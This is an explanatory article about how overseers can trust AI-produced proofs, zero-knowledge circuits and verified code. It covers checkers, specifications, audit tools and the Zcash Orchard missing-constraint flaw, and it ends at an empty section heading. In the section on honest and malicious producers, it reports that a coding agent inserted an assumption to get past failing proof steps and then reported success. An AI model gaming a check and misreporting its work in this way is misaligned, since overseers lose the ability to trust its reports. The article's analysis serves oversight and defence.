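# Overseeing AI-produced proofs, circuits and verified code that humans cannot inspect directly

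## What a checker guarantees and what an overseer still has to trust

AI systems now write mathematical proofs, cryptographic circuits and computer programs that are too long or intricate for a person to read in full. An overseer still has to decide whether to rely on them. The overseer may be a company that ships the program, a journal that publishes the theorem or the community behind a digital currency. Besides the artifact itself, the overseer's only evidence is usually the verdict of a checker, a program that accepts or rejects artifacts by fixed rules. A checker goes through every line, which no human reader of a very long proof can promise to do, but it examines only what its rules cover.

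Before AI, people could already write longer proofs than they could read. The operating system core seL4 has 8,700 lines of C, but its machine-checked proof of correctness, with supporting material, runs to some 200,000 lines, according to Donaldson (2026) in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*. AI systems have widened this gap between writing and reading. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* records that the company's model Claude wrote 13 million lines for its proof of the theorem. The stakes can be high, since *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) disclosed a flaw in the cryptocurrency Zcash that could have let an attacker create unlimited counterfeit coins without detection.

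### Zero-knowledge proofs and circuits

Cryptographers have faced a version of this problem for years. A zero-knowledge proof is a short proof that shows a claim about a computation is true without revealing the computation's private inputs. The prover makes the proof, and a program called the verifier accepts or rejects it. For instance, somebody withdrawing money from a private payment system can prove that it matches an earlier deposit without revealing which one. Because the proof is short, the verifier can also check the result of a very large computation with much less work than running it again.

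To prove anything about a computation, a developer must first express it as a circuit, which is a list of equations (called constraints) between numbers modulo a large prime. The prover supplies private values, called the witness, and the proof shows that these values satisfy every constraint. In *Automated Detection of Under-Constrained Circuits in Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023), Pailoor, Chen and colleagues state that if a program P turns an input x into an output y, the constraints R(x, y) must hold if and only if P(x) = y. A circuit is under-constrained when its constraints also allow values that the intended computation would never produce.

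Some developers write these equations more or less by hand. Others use a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), whose circuit describes how a whole processor works. A zkVM can prove that an ordinary program, called the guest program, ran correctly. All of a zkVM's guest programs depend on its circuit, so a single error in the circuit can affect them all.

The two properties of a proof system that matter most to an overseer are completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover. Soundness means that the verifier rejects false claims, except with negligible probability. The exception exists because the verifier relies on random challenges to the prover instead of repeating the computation. Most deployed systems replace the live exchange with the Fiat-Shamir method, in which the prover derives the challenges by hashing the transcript,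 a running record of the proof so far.

Both properties concern the constraints as written. A sound verifier establishes that some witness satisfies the circuit, but not that the circuit describes the computation its designers intended. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024), a survey of vulnerabilities in such systems, therefore rejects the common view that they are "just math". It distinguishes four layers, all of which contain errors in practice: the circuit, the compiler that translates it, the proof system itself and the application around it.

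### A circuit modulo 7

A textbook example shows how one missing equation undoes soundness. In arithmetic modulo 7 only the remainder after division by 7 counts, so 3 × 5 = 15 = 1. Every number except 0 has an inverse, a partner with which it multiplies to 1, and the inverse of 3 is therefore 5. The circuit should test whether its input is zero: y = 1 if x = 0, and y = 0 otherwise. Circuits offer addition and multiplication but no "if", so the prover supplies a helper value v. An honest prover sets v to the inverse of x, or to 0 when x = 0. The constraints are:

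- y = 1 − x·v
- x·y = 0

Veridise's *Non-Deterministic Witness*, a page of documentation from a company that audits such circuits, shows this test with and without the constraint x·y = 0. Real circuits use a prime with dozens of digits, but modulo 7 a tester can try every input there is:

| Input x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest v | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
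| Output y = 1 − x·v | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Product x·y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All seven runs satisfy both constraints and give the right output. If the constraint x·y = 0 is removed, the same runs still pass with the same outputs. So the correct circuit and the broken one both pass a test suite that covers every possible input.

These tests don't cover a prover who picks a different v. With both constraints in place, the choice of v does not affect the output. If x = 0, then y = 1 − 0·v = 1, whatever v is. If x is anything else, x·y = 0 forces y to be 0, because modulo a prime a product is zero only when one of its factors is. Without x·y = 0, a prover with x = 3 can set v = 0 and obtain y = 1 − 3·0 = 1, and the verifier accepts the claim that 3 is zero. For x = 3, the seven possible values of v produce all seven possible outputs, so the remaining equation does not restrict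 y. Of the 49 combinations of x and v, 36 give a wrong output that the circuit accepts when x·y = 0 is missing.

The same reasoning applies to a circuit of any size. Removing a constraint can only enlarge the set of values that the circuit accepts, so a missing constraint never makes an honest run fail. An unnecessary constraint makes some legitimate run fail, and somebody is likely to notice. This is why *Towards Fuzzing Zero-Knowledge Proof Circuits* (Chaliasos, Al-Fath and Donaldson, 2025) finds completeness errors relatively easy to test for and soundness errors hard. To expose a soundness error, a tester has to produce a witness that the circuit should reject and check whether the circuit accepts it.

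In *Lie to Me*, Watzinger, Wüstholz and colleagues (2026) tested the compilers and libraries of four languages for writing circuits. They found 13 bugs, seven of which affected soundness. With the same testing budget, an established method that relies on valid executions found none of the soundness failures that their tests with invalid witnesses had revealed.

Automatic warnings are of limited help with the zero test. Veridise's tool flags the step that computes v because such steps often lack a constraint, but it also flags that step in the correct circuit, where nothing is wrong (a false positive). The tool cannot tell the flawed circuit from the correct one because it has no information about what the circuit is meant to do. Somebody has to write that down in a form a machine can use.

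### Specifications, proof assistants and kernels

A specification is the exact statement of what an artifact is supposed to do or prove. Formal verification means proving, with machine-checked steps, that a system meets its specification. People and AI systems write such proofs in a proof assistant, software such as Lean or Rocq in which a machine can check every step. A complete theorem can fit on one line of Lean:

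`example : 2 + 2 ≠ 5 := by decide`

The part before `:=` is the statement, which serves here as the specification. The part after it calls `decide`, one of Lean's tactics, which are programs that construct proofs. Tactics can be large and complicated, and some have bugs. But every proof then goes to the kernel, the part of the proof assistant that accepts or rejects it, so a faulty tactic leads to a rejected proof rather than a false theorem. Lean's manual describes a minimal kernel that only checks finished proofs.

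When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in use. The kernel does not check whether the statement is the one the user wanted. For example, 2 + 2 ≠ 5 is true but tells the user less than 2 + 2 = 4. Definitions matter just as much, since 3 × 5 = 1 is false for whole numbers but true modulo 7, and the two claims can look identical on the page. *ProofStudio* (2026), a paper on a browser-based tool for learning proof assistants, uses "verification" only for showing that a statement follows from its assumptions, and "validation" for asking whether the statement captures the intended requirement.

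The modulo-7 circuit shows how much the choice of specification matters. A good specification states that for all x, v and y, if y = 1 − x·v and x·y = 0, then y = 1 when x = 0, and y = 0 when x is not 0. This covers every v, including values that no honest prover would supply. For the circuit without x·y = 0, the corresponding statement is false, so a working kernel will reject every attempt to prove it. Another specification might state only that for every x there is a v for which the constraints hold and y is correct. This is completeness, and it holds for both circuits. An overseer who is told that a circuit is "formally verified", and does not ask against which specification, could therefore have the broken one.

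Even so, formal verification lets the overseer read the specification instead of the proof. Donaldson describes a division of labor that suits AI well, because finding a proof is hard but a machine can easily check one. An AI system's mistakes waste time and computing power, but they cannot get a false statement accepted as a theorem as long as the kernel, a separate program that checks the proofs, works correctly. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) is more skeptical, arguing that if an AI-written formal proof is short enough to inspect, people could have verified it informally, and if it is too long, they have to trust the AI system after all. This does not follow for the proof itself, because the kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. The worry does apply to the specification, and the same paper lists a wrong specification among the method's limits.

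### Four places where an error can sit

An artifact that has passed its checker can still mislead the overseer. The error may be in the artifact, the specification, the checker, or the underlying software and hardware.

Checkers exist to catch errors in the artifact. *ProofStudio* gives a recent example from mathematics, in which OpenAI withdrew three AI-generated manuscripts after a sign error invalidated one argument and two proofs that depended on it. A kernel rejects such a step, but only if someone has translated the argument into a proof assistant. Checking gives less assurance for circuits, because the verifier tests the witness against the circuit but does not test the circuit itself. If a constraint is missing, a verifier that works correctly may still accept false claims. Only an audit of the circuit or a proof about it can reveal the error.

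A product can be defective even if every step of its proof is correct, because the specification may be wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI coding agents wrote, along with machine-checked proofs that whole classes of defect are absent. One specification did not match the published standard for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, which caused a defect in the program's encoder. Standard test data, trials with other software and human review of the specifications caught what the proofs had missed. These checks all compare the artifact with something outside it, which a proof against a faulty specification cannot do.

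Reading the specification takes less work than reading the proof, but it still requires a specialist. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) acknowledges that formal statements are hard to read. In its approach, the AI agent supplies formal certificates that restate the specification in simpler vocabulary, and people must settle the requirements before any code exists. A specification written after the code may merely describe what the code does, including its errors.

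Evidence from before the current AI systems suggests that this is where errors collect. Researchers examined three formally verified distributed systems (programs that run across several computers), all written by people. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users, according to their summary, quoted by Jones (2017) in a mailing-list post, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. Faria (2017) added in a reply that more than eight months of searching had turned up no bug in the verified protocols, so verification apparently worked for the parts it covered. The bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the rest of the system.

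Checkers are programs, and they have bugs. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a flaw that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, including false ones. *Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) reports that a person working with an AI model found the flaw. The malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks were already possible. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports soundness defects in three proof checkers and five solvers, which are programs that settle logical questions automatically.

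Philipp also explains why a solver's errors can be hard to spot. Suppose a solver is asked whether a circuit allows two different outputs for the same input. If the answer is yes, the solver can present an example that anyone can confirm, but if it is no, there is no example to check. His remedy is to make the solver produce a certificate for its no answers, and to accept each one only after a separate, verified checker has approved the certificate. AI agents wrote those checkers and their proofs, and no person reviewed either.

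The checker and the artifact both depend on compilers, operating systems and processors. The developers of seL4 list what their proofs assume to be correct: the assembly code, the code that starts the system, the interface to the machine, the hardware, and the mechanism by which devices write to memory directly. Verification tools can shorten such a list. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output on supported types of processor, so nobody has to trust the compiler there. People review some low-level parts by hand, and these may still contain faults.

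The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a check's result to be valid but that the check does not test. Philipp attaches a manifest of the remaining trusted base to each artifact. In his system, this includes the kernel of the proof assistant Isabelle, two compilers, the programs that read input files and the human review of specifications. An overseer can use the manifest to question specific items, which the word "verified" alone does not allow.

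### Honest and malicious producers

How strictly the overseer should check depends on who made the artifact and how. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* calls a proof attempt "honest" if its goal is to create a valid proof, even if the producer makes mistakes or the tactics have bugs. It uses "malicious" for code written to trick the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system, and explicitly includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category.

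An AI system that developers reward for passing a check can end up exploiting the check, whether or not it intends to deceive. Philipp cites an industrial report of a coding agent that got past failing parts of a proof by inserting an assumption, and then reported success. He designs his checks as if the agents were adversaries rewarded for a passing verdict, though he does not suppose that they are out to do harm. This is the safer assumption for an overseer who cannot read the artifact, and so cannot tell an accidental loophole from a deliberate one.

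Soundness in zero-knowledge systems is likewise defined as a guarantee against dishonest provers. The broken modulo-7 circuit gives correct answers as long as every prover computes v as intended. Its author may be honest and have forgotten one line, but a dishonest prover can exploit the omission.

For Lean, the manual sets out checks of increasing strictness:

| Check | What it adds | What can still get through |
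|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem | Gaps and unsound axioms in imported files |
| List of axioms | Reveals gaps and extra assumptions anywhere in the chain of theorems | Programs that add theorems without passing them to the kernel |
| lean4checker | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again | Corrupted files, or code that changes how Lean interprets the statement |
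| comparator | Compares the result with a trusted statement, isolates the untrusted code and can use several independent kernels | A misleading trusted statement, a bug common to all the kernels, or a breach of the isolation |

In everyday work among honest users, the check marks suffice. The Lean Language Reference recommends using comparator for any proof that may be malicious. The overseer, or someone the overseer trusts, first writes a file with the theorem's statement but no proof. The untrusted party then submits a proof, and comparator checks that its statement and all the definitions behind it match the trusted file exactly. Using several kernels guards against a bug in any one of them, but not against a bug they share.

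The mathematician Terence Tao warned in February 2026 that an AI-generated Lean proof can be worthless as a certificate if no Lean expert has supervised it. The proof may rely on extra axioms or malicious code, both of which comparator is designed to catch. It may also prove a statement with a subtle error that makes it true on a technicality. If that error is already in the trusted file, it passes every check in the table. Tao considers this risk greatest when an AI system has written both the statement and the proof. Donaldson recommends reviewing specifications carefully and testing them, much as one would test a program.

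## Known flaws in zero-knowledge circuits and the tools that look for them

Auditors and researchers have reported well over a hundred flaws in zero-knowledge systems. An overseer can learn from this record which errors occur in practice and which ones the available tools find. The 2024 survey by Chaliasos and colleagues was the first large attempt to count these flaws.

The survey covers 141 vulnerabilities that became public between 2018 and 2024, in systems that human developers wrote. It draws on 107 security audit reports, 16 vulnerability disclosures and the bug trackers of popular projects. It includes only critical and high-impact findings from the audits, and leaves out ordinary software errors unrelated to the proofs. Most of the flaws, 99, were in the circuit. Another 23 were in the proof system, mostly in verifiers with missing or faulty checks (a common error is to leave part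 of the transcript out of the hash). The application around the proof had 13, and the compiler had 6.

Of the 99 circuit flaws, 95 broke soundness and 4 broke completeness, although one of the survey's tables gives 94 and 5. This imbalance is partly because missing constraints, unlike extra ones, do not make honest runs fail and so are harder to notice. The choice of sample probably adds to it, since an auditor is less likely to rate a failed proof as critical than a forged one.

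People who look for completeness flaws often find them. In 2025 Chaliasos, Al-Fath and Donaldson tested zk-regex, a library that turns text patterns into circuits, by comparing its answers with Python's. Testing for an hour a day for a week, they found 13 flaws. Eight were completeness flaws, and in the other five an honest prover got a wrong answer. They found no soundness flaws because their tests never altered a witness.

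### Why constraints go missing

The most common cause of the 99 circuit flaws in the survey was incorrectly translating ordinary program logic into constraints, which accounted for 34 of them. Developers have to build fractions and "if" statements from additions and multiplications. They may overlook a corner case, or remove a necessary constraint while trying to make the circuit more efficient.

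In 25 cases, a reusable circuit did not check its inputs. Some developers forgot the check, and others expected the calling code to make it but did not document this clearly. In another 14, the program computed a value correctly, but no constraint forced the prover to use that value. Nine flaws came from reusing a circuit in a setting it did not fit, and eight from arithmetic that wrapped around the prime, as 3 × 5 does modulo 7. The remaining nine had other causes, such as declaring a value private when it should have been public.

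Figures from the audit firm Veridise also suggest that missing constraints are serious. According to its *Lessons from the auditing trenches*, 90% of the missing-constraint flaws in its last 100 audits were critical or high in severity, the highest rate of any type of flaw. Veridise does not say how many such flaws it found. It was also twice as likely to find a critical issue in its audits of zero-knowledge systems as in its other audits. Veridise sells such audits and develops a tool that searches for missing constraints, so it has a commercial interest in these numbers.

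Veridise recommends "negative tests", in which a developer submits values that the circuit should reject, such as a key that does not belong to the user. If the circuit accepts them, a constraint is missing. These tests work for errors the developer has thought of. Auditors have mostly looked for other errors by reading the code. Only 5 of the 75 audit reports that contained relevant flaws mentioned a tool made for zero-knowledge circuits.

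### Static analysis and solvers

Most of these tools analyze Circom, a widely used language in which the developer writes the computation and the constraints side by side. One Circom operator assigns a value and adds the matching constraint, while another only assigns the value. Developers need the second operator for steps like finding an inverse, which additions and multiplications cannot express directly, and they must then write the constraint themselves.

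Static analysis looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. Circomspect, for example, warns about plain assignments, while ZKAP traces which values depend on which others. Static tools are often fast, but they sometimes flag correct code, as the false positive on the zero test showed, and they miss flaws that match none of their patterns.

Solver-based tools test something more exact: whether the constraints allow two different outputs for the same input. For the zero test, the solver searches for numbers x, v, v′, y and y′ that satisfy all of these conditions:

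- y = 1 − x·v and x·y = 0
- y′ = 1 − x·v′ and x·y′ = 0
- y ≠ y′

No such numbers exist, so each input has only one possible output. If the developer leaves out the constraint x·y = 0, then x·y′ = 0 is also missing, and the solver can return x = 3, v = 5 and v′ = 0, which give y = 0 and y′ = 1. Picus, which Pailoor and colleagues presented in 2023, works this way.

A circuit can pass a uniqueness test and still give a wrong output. For example, a circuit whose only constraint is y = 0 passes, although its output is wrong for x = 0. Solvers also often run out of time on large circuits. Some tools, such as CIVER, can check further conditions if the user writes them down, which takes work and some knowledge of what the circuit is for.

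### A solver that reported no solution

A clean result from these tools can also be wrong because of a bug in the solver. cvc5, a solver that several circuit-checking tools use, reported some solvable equations as unsolvable until its developers merged a fix in February 2026. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* explains how the company found the bug while testing its verification tool, NAVe.

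The solver cvc5 had a bug in a shortcut for binary digits. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then 2a + b is at most 3, so the equation 2a + b = 4 has no solution and the solver can stop. But cvc5 applied this reasoning without first checking that a and b were binary digits. Given only 2a + b = 4, it reported that there was no solution, although a = 2 and b = 0 solves the equation. The fix moved six lines of code so that cvc5 makes this check before using the shortcut.

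A tool that searches for a counterexample treats "no solution" as "no flaw", so the bug could have made a broken circuit appear verified. NAVe and the open-source version of Picus both use the affected part of cvc5. TBTL does not name any circuit that passed because of the bug. Philipp's certificates are meant to catch this kind of error.

### Fuzzing the program as well as its inputs

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for wrong behavior. An ordinary fuzzer lets the original program compute the witness, so it never simulates a dishonest prover. *ZKFUZZ* (Takahashi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool, zkFuzz, that addresses this by also changing the program that computes the witness. The tool uses a definition of a flaw that covers both the program and the constraints.

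Let P be the program and C the constraints. For an input x, P either produces intermediate values z and an output y, or stops with an error. T(P) is the set of all triples (x, z, y) that P can produce, and S(C) is the set of all triples that satisfy the constraints. The definition then reads:

- C is under-constrained if some triple in S(C) has an input and output (x, y) that no triple in T(P) has.
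- C is over-constrained if some triple in T(P) is missing from S(C).

The zero test modulo 7 shows why whether a circuit is under-constrained depends only on the input x and the output y, not on z, which here is the helper value v. The honest program produces 7 triples, one for each x, but the correct circuit accepts 13, because any of the 7 values of v works when x = 0. Both sets contain the same 7 input-output pairs, so the 6 extra triples don't let anyone prove anything false. Takahashi and colleagues work through the same circuit modulo 3 and report that earlier static tools wrongly flagged it.

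Over-constraint does depend on z, because if the constraints reject the intermediate values that the honest program computes, the prover cannot make a proof even when the output is right.

The definition also covers inputs on which the program is supposed to stop. For example, the open-source circuit zk_whitelist compares two addresses. Its developer used an assertion to require that they match, but an assertion only stops the Circom program when it fails and adds no constraint. A prover who did not run the original program could therefore get a proof accepted for two different addresses. A solver that looks for two different outputs for the same input misses this flaw, because each pair of addresses has only one possible output. The developer confirmed the flaw and fixed it.

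Takahashi and colleagues prove that deciding whether a circuit is under-constrained is NP-complete, which means that there is probably no efficient method that works for every circuit. zkFuzz searches for examples instead:

1. It generates inputs, favoring numbers near zero and just below the prime, where many bugs occur.
2. It makes altered copies of the program by removing assertions and changing what the program assigns to its values.
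3. It runs the original and the altered programs on the same inputs, and checks each result against the unchanged constraints.
4. If an altered program gives a different output that the constraints accept, zkFuzz reports an under-constrained circuit. If the constraints reject a result of the original program, it reports an over-constrained one.
5. It gives every altered program a score for how far its results are from satisfying the constraints, and builds the next round mainly from those that came closest.

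The altered program simulates a dishonest prover. zkFuzz gives a concrete example of each flaw it finds, which developers can check without trusting the tool.

The researchers ran zkFuzz and four earlier tools on 452 Circom circuits from public projects, with a limit of two hours for each circuit. They checked every report by hand and counted 88 distinct flaws that at least one tool had found:

| Tool | Method | Flaws found | False positives |
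|---|---|---|---|
| Circomspect | Static analysis | 63 | 74 |
| ZKAP | Static analysis | 43 | 41 |
| Picus | Solver | 22 or 23, depending on the solver | 0 |
| ConsCS | Solver | 14 | 0 |
| zkFuzz, basic version | Fuzzing | 79 | 0 |
| zkFuzz, guided by static analysis | Fuzzing | 84 or 85, depending on the random seed | 0 |

Of the 85 flaws, 59 were previously unknown. By publication, developers had confirmed 39 of these and fixed 14. According to the paper's introduction, nearly half of the flaws fell outside earlier definitions. In its detailed results, 55.2% were due to programs that should have stopped. Any tool that tests only for a unique output will miss these last flaws, however powerful its solver.

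The comparison is also less even than it looks in the table because, by those percentages, only about 40 of the flaws were of the kind that Picus and ConsCS look for. The 88 flaws also exclude any that all the tools missed, so 85 of 88 is not a detection rate for circuits in general. A missing constraint in one component is not always exploitable, because another part of the system may make the check. Chaliasos, Al-Fath and Donaldson advise testing such findings against the entire circuit.

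A more basic limit is that zkFuzz uses the developer's program as its specification. If the developer misunderstood the task and made the same mistake in both the program and the constraints, the two agree and zkFuzz misses the mistake. Takahashi and colleagues exclude from the tool's scope errors that lie only in the program's logic. They also exclude errors in compilers, provers and verifiers, some of which are covered by the tests by Watzinger and colleagues.

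### Results on flaws from real audits

Tool developers often choose the circuits they test their tools on. Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: ZKP Security Tools and Verification*, tested six automatic tools, including zkFuzz, on 70 Circom flaws that audits and public disclosures had documented. They ran the tools on each flawed circuit alone and, for the 56 flaws where the original code still compiled, on the entire project. The table shows how many flaws at least one tool found.

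| Cause of the flaw | Circuit alone | Entire project |
|---|---|---|
| Missing input constraints | 10 of 22 | 3 of 18 |
| Wrong translation of logic into constraints | 9 of 18 | 3 of 13 |
| Unsafe reuse of a circuit | 4 of 10 | 2 of 7 |
| Value assigned but not constrained | 6 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| Poor circuit design | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Errors in modular arithmetic | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Specification implemented wrongly | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
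| Other programming errors | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| All flaws | 32 of 70 (45.7%) | 11 of 56 (19.6%) |

The figures for entire projects are closer to an overseer's situation, because isolating the flawed circuit requires already knowing where the flaw is. Errors and timeouts explain much of the drop from isolated circuits to entire projects. Even on isolated circuits, CIVER found 20 flaws but failed with an error in 26 cases and timed out in 14. The tools did best on values without any constraint, which they can detect without information about the circuit's purpose, and found none of the design flaws.

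Results for the same tool vary widely between tests. Kolozyan and colleagues credit Circomspect with a single detection, but it found 63 of the 88 flaws in the zkFuzz study. The audit firm zkSecurity ran the older tools on what appears to be the same collection of 70 flaws. Its *Circom-Auditor* credits Circomspect with 13 of the 56 flaws in entire projects, all through general warnings, and reports that the firm's own language-model auditor found more than any of the older tools. The figures probably depend on whether a general warning near the flaw counts as finding it. A long list of such warnings is of limited use to an overseer unless somebody has time to examine each one.

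Kolozyan and colleagues also surveyed 48 developers and auditors, whom they reached mainly through personal contacts. About 70% thought existing tools adequately covered under-constrained circuits, which is hard to reconcile with the test results. Only 30% thought the tools adequately covered mismatches between a circuit and its intended meaning, which can't be detected without a specification.

### Proving a circuit correct

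Formal verification is the only one of these methods that can show that a whole class of flaws is absent. *Certifying Zero-Knowledge Circuits with Refinement Types* (Liu, Kretz and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early example, a programming language for circuits called CODA. Its users attach a logical condition to each input and output. For a circuit that compares two large numbers, a and b, the condition is that the output is 1 exactly when a is less than b. CODA then generates mathematical statements that, if all true, imply the circuit meets its specification.

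This comparison circuit had 15 such statements. The software proved ten automatically, and a person had to help prove the other five in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq). The researchers used CODA to rewrite 79 circuits from nine Circom projects, proved 61 correct and discovered six previously unknown flaws in the original projects. People did this careful work before AI systems could write such proofs at scale. The proofs cover only the rewritten circuits, so a project that keeps its Circom version can fix the flaws found but has no guarantee that its own circuits are correct.

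More recent efforts concentrate on zkVMs, where a proof about one circuit benefits every guest program. The central theorem is usually that any witness satisfying the constraints corresponds to a correct run of the processor. For most zkVMs, a run is correct if it follows RISC-V, a public standard for processor instructions. As with the zero test, the theorem is false if the part of the circuit it covers is missing a constraint needed for soundness.

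The theorem applies to a model of the circuit inside the proof assistant, so someone has to make sure the model matches the code in use. Kolozyan and colleagues describe several ways to build the model. A program can extract the constraints automatically, but that program then becomes part of the trusted base. A person or an AI agent can write the model and then test it against the code. The team that modeled the zkVM Jolt compared tables of up to 65,536 entries in full and sampled larger ones at random. Developers can also write the circuit in the proof assistant from the start, which removes the gap between model and code but requires rewriting existing circuits.

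By July 2026, no one had formally verified an entire zkVM. The proofs for OpenVM's constraints, for instance, assume that the mechanism connecting the parts of the circuit is sound. Some finished proofs cover code that is no longer in use, because zkVMs can change several times a year.

### Valid programs that cannot be proved

zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* (2026) observes that formal verification of zkVM constraints has almost entirely targeted soundness and usually leaves out completeness. Completeness is left out because proving it is a much larger task. It depends on the prover's software, including the part that computes the witness, whereas soundness must hold even if the prover is dishonest, so a proof of soundness can ignore that software.

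The companies Succinct and Nethermind verified the soundness of the core instructions of SP1 Hypercube, a zkVM, and stated that they had not verified completeness. Their proof was correct, but a completeness bug later turned up in the part it did not cover.

Such bugs matter more as blockchains come to depend on these proofs. Ethereum's developers want each block of transactions to include a proof, so that participants no longer have to repeat every transaction. If a valid block contains an instruction that the zkVM cannot prove, the chain may stall even though nobody has cheated. An attacker could also deliberately submit a transaction that triggers the bug.

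zkSecurity built its tool zkvmBlast, with part of the money coming from the Ethereum Foundation, to look for these bugs. The tool runs the same program on several zkVMs and on Spike, a simulator that serves as the reference for RISC-V, and reports any important disagreement. It can also act as a dishonest prover by introducing a single error into the witness and checking whether an unmodified verifier accepts the resulting proof. In this way zkSecurity reproduced a known soundness flaw in the zkVM RISC0, whose memory check had let a dishonest prover forge what the program read. RISC0's developers have fixed it.

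The first tests revealed seven new bugs in three zkVMs, including three completeness bugs. SP1's developers have since fixed one of these, which involved a register (a small storage location in the processor) that always holds 0 in RISC-V. A program may write 10 to this register, and a correct processor discards the number. In SP1, one part of the circuit computed the 10 while another required the register to hold 0. No witness could satisfy both, so a valid program had no proof.

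The other four bugs were in the executor, the part of a zkVM that runs the guest program before anything is proved. An executor can depart from the RISC-V standard even when the proof system works correctly. If the constraints accept the resulting run, the verifier certifies a run that the standard does not allow. The prover or the verifier stopped all four bugs before this happened. But developers usually test their programs on the executor alone, because making proofs is slow, and an executor that accepts an invalid program gives them no warning. In one case the zkVM reported that it had completed the proof, and the error appeared only when the verifier rejected it.

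## The Zcash Orchard flaw: one missing constraint, unnoticed for four years

An under-constrained circuit could have let an attacker counterfeit Zcash coins. People wrote the circuit, and several firms audited it before it went live in May 2022. It handled real money for four years before a security researcher working with an AI auditor found the missing constraint in May 2026.

### What the circuit has to guarantee

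Zcash users can hide the sender, recipient and amount of a payment by keeping their coins in a shielded pool. Orchard was the newest of these pools when the flaw came to light. *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026), published by BlockSec, a company that sells audits, explains how Orchard works. Coins in the pool are notes, private records of an amount and the address that owns it. To spend a note, the owner publishes a nullifier, a number that the wallet computes from the note and one of the owner's secret keys. The nullifier doesn't reveal which note it belongs to, but the network rejects any nullifier that has appeared before.

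This prevents people from spending a note twice only if each note has exactly one nullifier. The network cannot check that directly, because the note and the keys stay secret. Instead, the spender's wallet supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the spender owns the note, that the nullifier is correct and that the amounts balance. The Orchard circuit defines what this proof must show.

The circuit connects a note to its owner's keys through the address. Every address corresponds to two points on an elliptic curve, a curve on which any two points can be added to give a third. One is the base point, g. The other, pk, is g multiplied by a secret number called the viewing key, ivk:

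pk = [ivk] g

Multiplying a point by 13, for example, means adding 13 copies of it. For a given address, only one viewing key satisfies the equation. The wallet derives the viewing key from other keys, including the one that determines the nullifier. So if the circuit enforces the equation, a spender has to use the note's keys and can produce only one nullifier.

### The missing constraint

A viewing key is far too large for the circuit to add one copy of g at a time, so it uses repeated doubling. To reach 13g, it would start with g, double it and add g (3g), double that (6g), then double again and add g (13g). The circuit has a separate place for the base point g at each step. The values in these places are unrelated numbers unless a constraint connects them, even though a programmer may think of them all as the same point.

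The multiplication is part of halo2_gadgets, a library of reusable circuits. The developers' notice about the flaw, *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026), locates the error in the middle stage of the calculation, which uses a faster formula for adding points. One constraint made all copies of the base point in this stage equal to each other, but none made them equal to g. A proof therefore showed that the prover had multiplied some point by the viewing key, but not that this point was the one from the address.

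The halo2 proof system has one function that writes a value into the circuit, and another that also adds a constraint tying the value to its source. The Zcash developers had used the first where they needed the second. Circom developers make the same mistake when they assign a value and forget the matching constraint. The Zcash developers fixed the flaw by using the second function for the first copy of the base point. The existing constraint then tied the other copies to the correct value too.

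An honest wallet always fills in the right point, so ordinary payments did not reveal the gap, as in the zero test. But a dishonest prover could have passed the address check with keys that did not belong to the note, and then spent the same note repeatedly, each time with a new nullifier that looked valid. The developers' notice also describes a risk of theft. Some users keep their spending keys on a separate hardware device, while the wallet software on their computer holds only the viewing key. An attacker who broke into that software could have spent the user's notes without the spending keys.

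Wilcox and colleagues write that an attacker could have counterfeited an unlimited amount within Orchard, while the developers' notice rules out unlimited inflation of the total supply. Both are correct, because Zcash has a safeguard called the turnstile, which publicly counts the coins entering and leaving each pool and rejects any withdrawal that would bring the total taken out above the total put in. Suppose users have deposited 100 coins and an attacker creates 1,000 false ones. At most 100 coins can leave the pool, so the supply outside it remains correct. But every false coin that leaves takes the place of a real one, so the honest users who withdraw last lose their money.

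### The audits that missed it

At least four firms examined the code before launch. *Audits and Historical Issues*, a guide for Orchard contributors, lists reviews of halo2 by Trail of Bits and NCC Group in 2021, both covering the halo2_gadgets library. In 2022 Least Authority audited the Orchard code and QEDIT audited the circuit.

The guide also lists the kinds of problem that recurred in the audit findings, such as the risk that the faster formula for adding points might receive inputs for which it is undefined. The auditors evidently examined the formula used in the flawed stage closely, but they seem not to have noticed that nothing tied its input to the address. Such an omission is easy to overlook because the code that is present does what it should.

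In spring 2026, Least Authority had also spent seven weeks on an AI-assisted audit of five Zcash code repositories, including Orchard and halo2. The firm used Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 to collect possible flaws for two to three weeks, then spent three weeks sorting through them and writing reports. It rejected many duplicates and false positives and confirmed 47 issues, six of them high severity.

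Least Authority delivered its final reports on May 29, the day the Orchard flaw became known. One of its high-severity findings was in halo2, but the firm's summary does not describe that finding or mention the Orchard flaw. The developers credit someone else with discovering the flaw, and BlockSec says earlier audits of the circuit with older models had missed it.

### What the model did and what Hornby did

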